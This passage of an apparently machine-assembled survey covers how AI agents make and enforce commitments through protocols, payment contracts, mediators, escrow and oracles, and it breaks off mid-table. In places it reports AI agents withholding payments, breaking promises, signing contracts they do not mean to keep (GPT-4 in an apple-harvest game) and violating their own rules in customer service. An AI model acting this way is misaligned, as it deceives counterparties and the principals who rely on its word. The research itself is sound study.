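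The log can show that the program reported 96 matches, but not whether the buyer's own labels were correct, whether the seller knew which records were in the sample, how carefully it labelled the other 900, or whether it gave anyone else a copy of the records. The buyer could also cheat by supplying wrong labels for the sample, so that good work fails and it keeps its 10. This would be harder if the buyer had to submit its 100 labels to the counting program before seeing the seller's work, though it could still submit wrong ones.

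*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual proposal to the body that standardizes internet protocols, describes a contract that both agents sign and lists the gaps in its own first version. That version linked to the acceptance test but did not fix the test's content, so a buyer could swap in a different test after signing. It also defined no record of the delivery, so if a seller supplied no evidence, there was nothing anyone could prove false.

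The revised contract includes a hash of the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The seller must also submit a signed delivery record with a hash of its work, and missing evidence counts as failure. For jobs that a challenger can check by running them again, the record must also include a hash of the input. Otherwise the challenger could rerun the job on different data and have an honest seller judged at fault.

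Sharma also warns against tests that a seller can pass by returning almost nothing. If the labelling contract required only that 95% of the *returned* labels match, one correct label would be enough, so the contract also has to require the seller to return all 1,000.

Even a well-drafted contract is hard to check if the agents see events in different sequences. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) found this problem in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard for how shopping agents check out with merchants. Suppose an agent changes an order from two chairs to one, then confirms the order without waiting for a reply. If the confirmation arrives before the change, the merchant ships two chairs. UCP relies on agents waiting for each reply, but its description leaves this implicit.

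Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout in a formal language that specifies who may supply each piece of information, which messages must come first, and which outcomes are mutually exclusive. For example, only the merchant can set the total. A small program shows each agent which messages it may send next, and agents built this way worked with Google's sample merchant. However, the rules don't cover what agents owe. The published checkout has no deadlines, so a merchant can receive the payment details, stop responding, and leave the purchase unfinished without breaking a rule.

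### What current protocols record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In its July 2026 version, each request now carries the client's identity and capabilities, and the protocol no longer keeps sessions linking one request to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep information between requests gives the agent a reference, which the agent passes back in later calls. For long jobs, an extension called Tasks lets the server return a task reference that the agent uses to check progress. The server decides whether a request becomes a task, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

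Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents hand work to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes four core objects in A2A. An Agent Card identifies an agent and lists what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with a state and a history, a Message carries text or data, and an Artifact is what the task produced. In the labelling job, the buyer would see a task move from "submitted" through "working" to "completed", then receive the labels as an artifact. The buyer would not see the seller's tools, memory or plans, a principle that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls opaque execution.

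The seller sets the task's status itself, so "completed" means only that the seller considers the job done. If the seller promised 95% accuracy, that promise would normally be free text in a message with the task number attached.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the risk that a shopping agent misuses its principal's money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It relies on mandates, which are signed permissions that merchants and payment companies can verify. Suppose the buyer's principal will be away for the day:

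1. The principal signs "open" mandates that let the buyer agent spend up to 12 on labelling 1,000 records. It does this on a screen that runs without a language model.
2. The seller signs an offer to do the job for 10.
3. The buyer agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase and its payment.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the principal's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment.
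5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The agent must not present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent it from approving several purchases on one permission.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw and approved, but not whether the labels were any good. The specification leaves the handling of disputes to others. It also doesn't cover how one shopping agent could pass its mandate to another, which would matter if the buyer agent hired a second agent to do the shopping.

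The seller's signed offer is the closest thing in AP2 to a promise between agents. It lists the items and the price, and AP2 describes it as non-repudiable, meaning the seller can't later deny having made it. According to the documentation of UCP, which works with AP2, signed commitments keep the price and terms from changing during a purchase. The offer could also describe the labels as 95% accurate, but AP2 has no step to test them.

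x402, which Coinbase introduced in 2025, handles payment alone. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies that payment is required and gives a price and an account. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers. Eco, a company that sells payment services, accordingly lists x402 under settlement and AP2 under authorization. An x402 record can prove that the agent paid, but not that it received what it paid for.

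| What the record shows | Where current protocols keep it | In the labelling job |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A2A Agent Card, client details in MCP requests | Which agent offered to label the records |
| A principal's authorisation | AP2 mandates | The buyer agent may spend up to 12 |
| Task status | A2A Task, MCP Tasks extension | The seller reports that it has finished |
| Payment | AP2 payment receipt, x402 | The buyer paid 10 |
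| A promise by one agent to another | The seller's signed offer in AP2, otherwise mostly plain text | The seller offered 1,000 labels for 10, with accuracy included only if somebody wrote it in |

Even if the first four records were all in order, the buyer could still have useless labels. Sharma argues more generally that no agent standard specifies who owes whom, and how much, when the work is wrong. PACT therefore makes liability a required part of the contract. In its sample contract for a job priced at 180, the seller deposits 18 and can owe at most 180 under the contract. PACT is still an experiment, and Sharma will count it a success only if two independently built services can settle contracts with it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the protocols for tools, messages and payments are still being standardized, so developers could build commitments into them now instead of adding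 them later.

### Languages for arranging a deal

Several research groups have proposed languages in which agents, or their developers, can write down a whole interaction before it starts. One approach is a choreography, a single script for all parties that a compiler splits into a separate program for each. In the standard example, a buyer sends a book title, the seller replies with a price, and if the price is within budget, they exchange the book and the money. Since both programs come from one script, each can handle the messages the other sends, and the two can't get stuck waiting for each other.

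*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) extends this guarantee to language models. Its scripts fix who sends messages to whom and leave the unpredictable parts to the models. The guarantee still applies if a model writes a new script during a job.

But the guarantee holds only if the agents run the programs they were given. In the bookseller example, the seller's program sends the book and then waits for the money. A buyer that runs a different program can take the book without paying.

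In *Pact* (unrelated to Sharma's proposal), Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) object that a choreography does not explain why a self-interested agent would follow it. A script in their language specifies where an agent makes a choice, what each agent cares about, and facts that neither controls, such as the quality of the book. Each script corresponds to a game, which an agent can analyse before agreeing to take part. An agent states which things it values but not how much it values them, because no sensible negotiator would reveal that honestly.

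In the bookseller game, the seller knows the book's quality, but the buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price whatever the quality. A buyer that anticipates this gives the price less weight. The result reproduces part of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a 1970 account of trade in which only sellers know the quality of their goods.

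This kind of analysis could help an agent avoid deals that the other side has reason to break. In the published example, however, the agents choose only the price and whether to buy, and the exchange goes ahead once the buyer accepts. Testing whether the buyer would pay would require adding non-payment to the script as a choice. The work is at an early stage, and Gopinathan and colleagues have yet to prove that their translation from scripts to games is correct.

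In the tile game of Wyse and colleagues, a structured contract took effect only after both agents accepted the written version. Without a contract, the agents could still promise to pay for each other's later moves. They failed to honour 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they ran out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. With a structured contract, the agents made 38% fewer such promises, since the contract already secured some of the squares they needed.

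On boards where only one agent needed help, the dependent agent earned 68% more with these contracts than without a contract, while the independent agent earned about the same. The independent agent could have demanded something in return for its help, but in about half of these games the two agreed to cover the same number of squares. On the same kind of board, only one agent stood to receive any points in 39% of the contracts that transferred points instead of chips. The format therefore affects what agents agree to, as well as how precisely they express it.

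The game enforced the contracts, and an agent that had promised a chip it no longer held ended with a score of zero. The experiment therefore does not show what a written record would achieve without enforcement.

### What a record can do without a penalty

A good record reveals a breach and shows who committed it, but it does not prevent or penalize the breach. If a log raised the chance of proving carelessness in the labelling job from 0.5 to 1, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from 8 to 4, but somebody would still have to find whoever is behind the signature and impose the penalty.

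Records have some value even when breaking a commitment carries no penalty. A seller whose labels passed the test can show the entry from 17:50 to anyone who accuses it of careless work. Agents that mean to cooperate can use the records to avoid misunderstandings about what they agreed to. Principals can also learn what their own agents have been doing, and some would want to know if their agent withholds final payments, as GPT-5.6-Sol often did in ContractSim.

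But a principal that is happy to save the money can read the same log and do nothing. In the example above, the log shows that the buyer broke its commitment at 20:00, but the buyer still has both the labels and its 10.

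## Contracts that attach payments to actions

In the labelling job, the buyer could keep both the labels and its 10 because the log recorded the breach but did not penalise it. In a payment contract, the agents agree beforehand that certain actions trigger a transfer of money from one to the other. If missing the deadline moved 12 from the buyer to the seller, withholding the 10 would leave the buyer 2 worse off than paying on time.

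### How a transfer changes a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Now add a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner an amount *f*. The defector ends with 5 − *f* and the cooperator with *f*. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − *f*, so *f* must exceed 2. Against a defector, cooperating is better if *f* exceeds 1. Once *f* is above 2, a player therefore does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. With *f* = 3, the game becomes:

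| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **First player defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two players who understand this both cooperate, and neither pays. A smaller transfer of *f* = 1.5 makes cooperating the better choice only against a defector, where it earns 1.5 rather than 1. Against a cooperator, defecting and paying the transfer earns 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating.

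The deterrence condition gives the same threshold, because defecting on a cooperator gains 2 and the contract always takes *f* from the defector. But unlike a fine, a transfer goes to the player that the breach hurt. With *f* = 3, a cooperator whose partner defects gets 3 instead of nothing, so it risks less by trusting a stranger.

Payments can also enable a deal that was not possible in the original game. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player can give up its payoff of 1 to produce 10 for the other. The first player has no reason to do this unless the second commits to paying it 5 for doing so, which leaves both with 5.

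### Why one-sided offers fail

Each player could bind itself, without the other's agreement, to pay 3 if it defects alone. If both do this, they face the game in the table above, so a joint contract may seem unnecessary.

But the first player can do better by offering only 1.1, because the second player will still cooperate. If the first cooperates, the second gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, after paying what it offered. If the first defects, the second gets 1.1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first player can therefore defect, pay 1.1 and keep 3.9, instead of the 3 it would have earned by offering 3. The second player can make the same calculation, so neither can count on the other to offer enough.

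Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied binding offers of payments tied to actions in general and found that they do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write. Tewolde and colleagues note that the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the games where such offers fail. Simpler schemes, in which each player offers to reward the other for cooperating, can do better, but Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite an earlier proof that in certain Prisoner's Dilemmas the efficient outcome is still not an equilibrium.

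Requiring every player to accept a contract before it takes effect prevents this undercutting. A player that wants to pay 1.1 instead of 3 has to get its partner to agree, and the partner has no reason to. Each player then chooses between 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

A contract that takes effect only if both players accept it may still fail to produce cooperation. If the first player is going to refuse, the second player's signature changes nothing, so the second loses nothing by refusing too. Both can refuse and defect, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, but they also note that everyone refusing and defecting remains an equilibrium.

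### One agent proposes the terms

The rules for proposing a contract can remove the bad equilibrium. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards in games where each move changes the situation everyone faces next. They added a stage in which agents can agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions fixed in advance. In an earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), a single agent proposes the contract.

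In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player might propose a contract under which the second pays it 1.9 if both cooperate, and a lone defector pays 4.5. The second player gets 1.1 if it accepts and both cooperate, but 1 if it refuses, because both then defect. Its answer alone decides whether the contract takes effect, so it accepts, and the first player gets 4.9.

In this example, the proposer keeps nearly all of the gain from cooperation. This is unfair, but it makes the arrangement efficient because the proposer wants the total to be as large as possible. Haupt and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which the players' plans are rational from every point in the game onward) produces the best total outcome. The proof requires that agents can observe the whole state of the game and choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. When they see only part of the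 state, a richer set of contracts still raises the total, but the best outcome is no longer guaranteed.

Agents that learn by trial and error don't know what a contract is worth until they have played under it. Haupt and colleagues therefore designed a training method to help agents explore contracts, and tested it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

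*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for contracts that are both feasible and effective. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) found that a contract designer that cares about fairness can learn terms that equalize outcomes without reducing overall performance. This result depends on the designer having a reason to be fair, which an agent bargaining for its own principal may not have.

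### Handing the decision to a mediator

Agents can also make conditional commitments without payments. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator as a reliable party that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a rule fixed in advance. Agents can refuse and play for themselves.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. Each player now has three options:

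| | Second delegates | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player delegates, the first gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the second player doesn't delegate, the first does as well by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. As with contracts, universal defection is still an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by delegating when its partner doesn't.

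The mediator's rule has to protect a player who delegates when its partner doesn't. If the mediator always cooperated, that player would get nothing when its partner defected, so a rational player wouldn't use the mediator.

A payment contract needs an accurate record of what each player did. A mediator needs only a record of who has delegated to it, but it must be able to take the delegated action. A navigation service can choose routes for all the drivers who use it, and a program could release a file or place an order for two companies. But a mediator could ensure that the seller's 1,000 records were labelled carefully only by labelling them itself.

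### Language models that write their own contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, in over 50,000 decisions by language models. They tested five models but counted six entrants, because Gemini 3 Flash played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and two less familiar games.

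In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10, but the partner can get 20 by keeping everything.

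The agents designed their own contracts. Each agent proposed a whole number for every action, which a player choosing that action would receive from the others or pay to them. In a two-player game, a contract that makes every defector pay *f* has the same effect as the one above, because the payments cancel if both defect. The agents voted on the proposals, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. It took effect only if every player signed it. The agents proposed and voted on rules for mediators in the same way, then each decided whether to delegate to the mediator.

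The table breaks the scores down by game, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition with one partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
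| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did little better than mediators or repetition. In the trust game, repetition did best and contracts came third. Most of their advantage over mediators came from the three-player public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and one player who doesn't delegate is enough to make a cautious mediator defect for the other two. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

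Contracts worked poorly in the trust game because the models often proposed terms that were too weak. The partner gains 10 by keeping the returns, so a contract must take at least 10 from it to remove the temptation. Suppose a player that doesn't invest or doesn't share has to pay 5. The partner still does better by keeping the returns and paying, which leaves it with 15 and the investor with 5, instead of 10 each. The investor invests anyway, because it would get only 4 by not investing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals made full cooperation stable in 83% of cases, but each of the other models managed this in only 50% to 67%. In the public goods game, the proposals made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did, 94% of the time. These models could see every payoff, so agents that have to guess what their partners stand to gain would probably write weak contracts more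 often.

Payments can also leave an agent with fewer points than it would have had if everyone had defected. Transfers only move points between players, so other agents gain what it gives away. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have earned it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Its results in that game varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues saw Claude being "overly nice" under contracts.

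*Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*, a summary published by the cryptocurrency research organization Flashbots, reports a similar problem from an earlier project that applied formal contracting to Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game in which players harvest apples from a shared supply. Contracts led to the best outcome for the group in the simpler games but had mixed effects in harder ones. In the apple game, GPT-4 several times proposed or accepted contracts restricting the harvest when apples were plentiful around it, then picked the apples and paid the penalty. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 refused contracts more often. The summary gives no figures and the models date from 2023, but it suggests that an agent can sign a contract without planning to comply.

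### Cooperation under selection

A mechanism that works for today's mix of agents might fail once owners switch to whichever agents earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching by starting with equal shares of the six entrants and increasing the share of the better earners over 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the few cooperative agents lost to defectors. It rose to essentially 1 with contracts and mediators, and to 0.99 with repetition. The simulation could not include reputation, because each result there depends on a changing set of partners. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-best results at first but finished second-worst once the other agents had changed.

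The result is encouraging because it means that competition need not destroy cooperation when commitments are binding. But the evidence is narrow, because selection was limited to six existing entrants and mostly removed weaker ones that defected or handled the mechanism badly. A real market would also attract agents built to exploit contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents for future work. They also warn that cooperation between agents can harm others, as when sellers collude.

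Contracts did worse in the Stag Hunt, where talk alone can be enough. Agents averaged 4.3 out of a possible 5 with contracts, compared with 3.7 with no mechanism and at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged 3.5 with contracts. If agents have no reason to break a promise, a contract may add complications without solving a problem.

### Commitments during a bank run

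In the games so far, the payoffs stay the same while players negotiate. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested commitments where each agent's action changes what remains for the others. In their bank run, 15 depositors have about 1 each in a bank. A depositor who stays to the end gets 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, and one who leaves gets 1. The bank has little cash, so it must sell long-term assets at a loss to pay departing depositors. It fails if total withdrawals exceed 8.48. Everybody does better by staying if the others stay, but nobody wants to still have money in the bank if it fails.

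The study included two other settings. In one, a borrower needs eight lenders to renew loans that come due at different times. In the other, a crowdfunding project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played every combination of setting and mechanism five times. In each game, one model played every role.

Fu and colleagues compared a baseline without communication with three ways of committing. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offers to pay agents who commit, and agents who accept can't back out. In the second, the same party asks for commitments without paying, and agents can leave after one round's notice. In the third, participants form their own coalition, whose members can see one another's positions and leave only after giving notice. The software blocks any withdrawal that conflicts with a current commitment,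 so agents can't breach these commitments, even those that include a payment. Agents can choose what to reveal about their commitments but can't falsify it.

| Share of games that succeeded | No mechanism | Paid, no exit | Unpaid, exit with notice | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Loan renewal | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Crowdfunding | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

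All three mechanisms helped, but the one that paid agents to make the most binding commitments did worst in two of the three settings. One reason is that promising payments adds to the bank's debts. If every depositor stays, the bank ends with 18.175 and owes them 16.71, which leaves less than 1.5 for bonuses. Promising bonuses of 1 in total would lower the total withdrawals the bank can survive from 8.48 to about 3.9. Banks therefore made few paid offers. Committed deposits averaged 8.9 with payment, 10.2 with unpaid agreements and 11.9 with coalitions.

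Commitments also reassured agents that had not made one. The chance that an uncommitted depositor would withdraw stayed near 20% with coalitions but rose toward 53% in the baseline. One Claude depositor that had not signed an agreement put its own chance of withdrawing at 5%, citing the certified total that others had committed. Across the experiment, 82% of games succeeded when more than 45% of participants committed within three rounds, compared with 37% when at most 10% did. Some of that gap may arise because agents commit more readily when a game is already going well.

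Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation, but the crowdfunding results complicate this. Claude Sonnet 5 launched all five projects when the founder could pay backers and none under the other conditions. Without that model's results, the paid mechanism would have had no advantage in crowdfunding. Each model played only five games per cell, so differences of a few percentage points between mechanisms mean little.

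The experiment can't show how much the binding itself contributed, because the mechanisms changed several things at once. They differed in who proposed the commitment, whether it included a payment, how agents could leave and what agents could see. All three also gave agents more recent information than the baseline did. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would need further controls.

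### Promises and contracts side by side

The most useful control would let the same agents make promises in one condition and binding contracts in another. Fu and colleagues didn't run this control, although their baseline prompt for the bank run describes such a promise. It tells depositors that a commitment is "a promise, not a lock" and that the system will publish any breach. But the baseline gave depositors no way to make a commitment, so the text had no effect.

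In a tile game run by Wyse and colleagues, on boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 18 percentage points more often with an automatically enforced contract than when they could only trade on promises. This difference is a rough estimate of the effect of enforcement. But agents with a contract also had to write their terms in a fixed format before play began, so some of the gain may have come from clearer planning.

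The comparison in Tewolde and colleagues has the opposite gap, since its baseline agents could not talk at all. Talk would probably have added little in the one-shot dilemmas, given how often models break their promises. But the Stag Hunt and the bank run already have a cooperative equilibrium, so a clear and believable announcement might achieve much of what a contract does in those games, with less overhead.

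### Observation, enforcement and transferable money

The contract that requires a lone defector to pay 3 works because the record of who defected is always correct. Suppose instead that the record misreports each player's action one time in ten. Defecting then raises a player's chance of being recorded as a defector from 0.1 to 0.9, so a required payment of *f* adds 0.8*f* to its expected payment. To deter defection, this increase must exceed the gain of 2 from defecting, so *f* must be above 2.5. If the record is wrong more than one time in six, a payment of 3 is no longer enough. Mistaken records will also sometimes make an honest player pay.

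Payment is equally certain in these experiments because the software moves the points. As with any penalty, the transfer would have to be larger if players could sometimes avoid paying, and it would fail if they didn't have the money.

A transfer also has to be worth something to both sides. Points in a game have the same value for everyone, but Tewolde and colleagues note that people often can't transfer what they care about, such as an item with sentimental value. A principal that wants to damage a competitor might also gladly pay the agreed sum to do so.

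The parties must also know roughly how much each stands to gain from a breach. In the labelling job, carelessness saves the seller 4. If the buyer thinks it saves only 2, it may accept a contract under which the seller returns 3 for careless work. The seller will then sign, work carelessly and keep the extra 1. Even if the contract sets the right amount, the money must be available when the work turns out badly, and someone must decide that the seller owes it.

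## Escrow and smart contracts

A penalty works only if there is money to take. An escrow sets that money aside in advance, usually with a bank, a lawyer or a marketplace. A smart contract can also hold the money, and it can pay it out only as its code allows. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it.

Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, called the vending machine its primitive ancestor. A customer puts in coins, the machine releases a drink, and neither side has to trust the other. The machine protects its owner as long as breaking it open costs more than the till holds. Szabo wanted to build terms into other property in the same way. If a borrower stopped paying a car loan, for example, control of the car's keys could automatically return to the bank, though preferably not while the car was moving at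 high speed.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes the smart contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one, which agents need because nobody can sue them. A program can reliably hold money and follow rules, but acting as a court is much harder because the program has to judge whether the work was good.

### An escrow from start to finish

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out a draft standard for jobs between agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Under its rules, the labelling job would run like this:

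1. The buyer creates a job and names the seller, a deadline and an evaluator, who will judge the work. The buyer can still cancel.
2. The two agree on a price of 10, and the buyer pays it into the contract. From now until the deadline, the buyer can't withdraw the money on its own.
3. The seller labels the records and sends the contract a reference to the finished file, such as a hash.
4. The evaluator approves the work and the contract pays the seller, or the evaluator rejects it and the contract refunds the buyer.
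5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

Without a timeout, the money could sit in the escrow contract forever. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) notes that an early version of the online marketplace OpenBazaar had no timeout. It also recommends that an escrow be able to pay only the buyer or the seller. On Silk Road, an illegal marketplace, buyers sent their money to a mediator, who could keep it.

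The timeout in ERC-8183 favours the buyer, because a seller that has delivered good labels gets nothing if the evaluator stays silent. The draft also lets the buyer act as its own evaluator. A buyer that does this can reject good labels, or just wait, and keep both the labels and its 10. An independent evaluator protects the seller better, but the draft has no appeal against a wrong decision. The sample code published with the draft pays the evaluator its fee only if it approves the work, which gives it a reason to approve.

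### How large the bond must be

The core of ERC-8183 doesn't require a bond from the seller. Suppose the agents add one, so that the contract holds the price of 10 and a bond *B*, and a seller that fails the check loses both. The check catches 30% of careless work and wrongly fails 5% of careful work. Careful labelling still costs 6 and careless labelling 2, so the seller expects to earn:

- 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × *B* − 6 = 3.5 − 0.05*B* if it is careful
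- 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × *B* − 2 = 5 − 0.30*B* if it is careless

Without a bond, a careless seller earns 5 and a careful one earns 3.5. Careful work pays at least as well once 0.25*B* reaches 1.5, so the bond *B* must be at least 6. If the check caught 80% of careless work, a careless seller would expect to earn nothing even without a bond, so the buyer wouldn't need one.

This is the deterrence condition again, with the withheld price as part of the penalty:

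(share of careless work caught − share of careful work failed) × (10 + *B*) ≥ 4

The price alone is enough if the two shares are at least 40 percentage points apart.

A large bond can't fully make up for a poor check, because honest sellers pay for the check's mistakes. With a bond of 6, a careful seller expects to earn 3.2, compared with 4 under a perfect check. With a bond of 70, it would expect to earn nothing and would turn the job down.

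If the forfeited bond goes to the buyer, the buyer receives 16 when a check fails and also keeps the labels. The contract could destroy the bond instead, but the refund would still give the buyer a reason to want the check to fail.

### Deposits from both sides

One way to restrain the buyer is to make it post a deposit as well. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes such an escrow for digital goods. Suppose a file costs 10 and each side deposits 2. The seller publishes a contract with the price and the hash of the file, and the buyer pays in 12. The seller then sends the encrypted file directly to the buyer, who opens it and compares its hash with the published one.

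If the buyer accepts the file, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. To dispute the file, the buyer must send the contract the copy the seller signed, and the contract computes the hash itself. If the seller sent the wrong file, it loses its deposit and the buyer gets its 12 back. If the file was right, the buyer loses its deposit and the seller still gets the 10. The contract destroys what remains of a forfeited deposit after fees, so neither side profits from the other's loss. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty on both sides is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits.

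The proof assumes that both sides care only about their own money. A spiteful seller could send unreadable data, leaving the buyer with no valid evidence to submit. The contract then destroys everything it holds, so the seller loses 2 and the buyer loses 12. If the buyer never responds, the money stays locked permanently.

The scheme also requires both sides to know a hash in advance, which works for a film or a program that already exists. The labels don't exist when the agents sign, so nobody can compute their hash, and a hash check would reject a different set of labels that was just as good. Work done to order therefore needs some kind of judge.

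### An arbiter who is sometimes wrong

In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) asked how good the arbiter of an escrow dispute has to be. In this scheme, the buyer puts the price in escrow and the seller delivers. A buyer that claims nothing arrived must back the claim with a wager. The seller can then give up, or match the wager and go to the arbiter. The winner recovers its own wager and receives the price, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

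Suppose the price and the wager are both 10 and the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time. An honest seller facing a false complaint expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 by fighting it. A seller that never delivered expects to lose 6 by fighting, so it gives up. A buyer that received the goods foresees that the seller will fight, so it doesn't complain. If everyone reasons this way, no dispute reaches the arbiter.

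For a price *x* and an error rate *γ*, the wager *λ* must satisfy

*xγ* / (1 − *γ*) < *λ* < *x*(1 − *γ*) / *γ*

The wager must be large enough to discourage cheats from fighting a dispute, but small enough not to scare off honest sellers. If the price is 10 and the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time, any wager between 2.5 and 40 works. If the arbiter is wrong 45% of the time, the wager must be between about 8.2 and 12.2. If the arbiter is wrong 50% of the time, its rulings are no better than a coin toss and no wager works, although a wager equal to the price makes honesty no worse than cheating.

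Transaction fees weaken the incentive to be honest. In the example, honesty is worth 6 more than cheating, and a fee of 6 for each step in the contract would cancel that advantage. Agents that buy advice from each other for a few cents need very low fees.

A single error rate can also mislead, because what matters is the arbiter's accuracy on the particular breach that a seller would choose. An arbiter who inspects a sample of labels might have an excellent record across all disputes but catch only 30% of careless work. A careless seller would then expect to gain 4 by fighting.

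### The oracle problem

A smart contract can't read the labels, or anything else outside its blockchain, because all the computers that run it must get the same result and a web page might change between visits. The contract therefore relies on an oracle, a source that reports outside facts to it. If the oracle reports that bad labels passed, the contract will still pay for them. False reports have been expensive in finance. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites losses of over $400 million from 41 attacks on oracles in 2022 alone.

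The simplest oracle is an automatic test. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a system (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026) in which a company that runs an agent backs its promises to users with money in a smart contract. For example, the company might promise that the agent emails only people on a given list, which a small program can test against a log of the agent's tool calls. The user receives a signed hash after each log entry, so the company can't later alter the log undetected.

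A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The company has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, and it loses the claim if the log is missing or altered. If the verifier finds a breach, the contract pays the user. Otherwise the company keeps the user's bond.

Hua and colleagues ran such tests on logs from three benchmarks. The tests caught 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the clean ones. They caught over 90% of successful attacks by outsiders on an agent, but only 16% to 19% of the runs in which a customer-service agent broke its own rules. Much of the evidence they missed, such as a customer's consent, appeared only in conversation. After the researchers changed the software so that agents recorded consent as data, the customer-service figures rose to between 58% and 63%.

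The table shows the bond the labelling job would need if its check had the same error rates.

| Check | Careless work caught | Careful work failed | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, all benchmarks | 63.6% | 6.7% | None |
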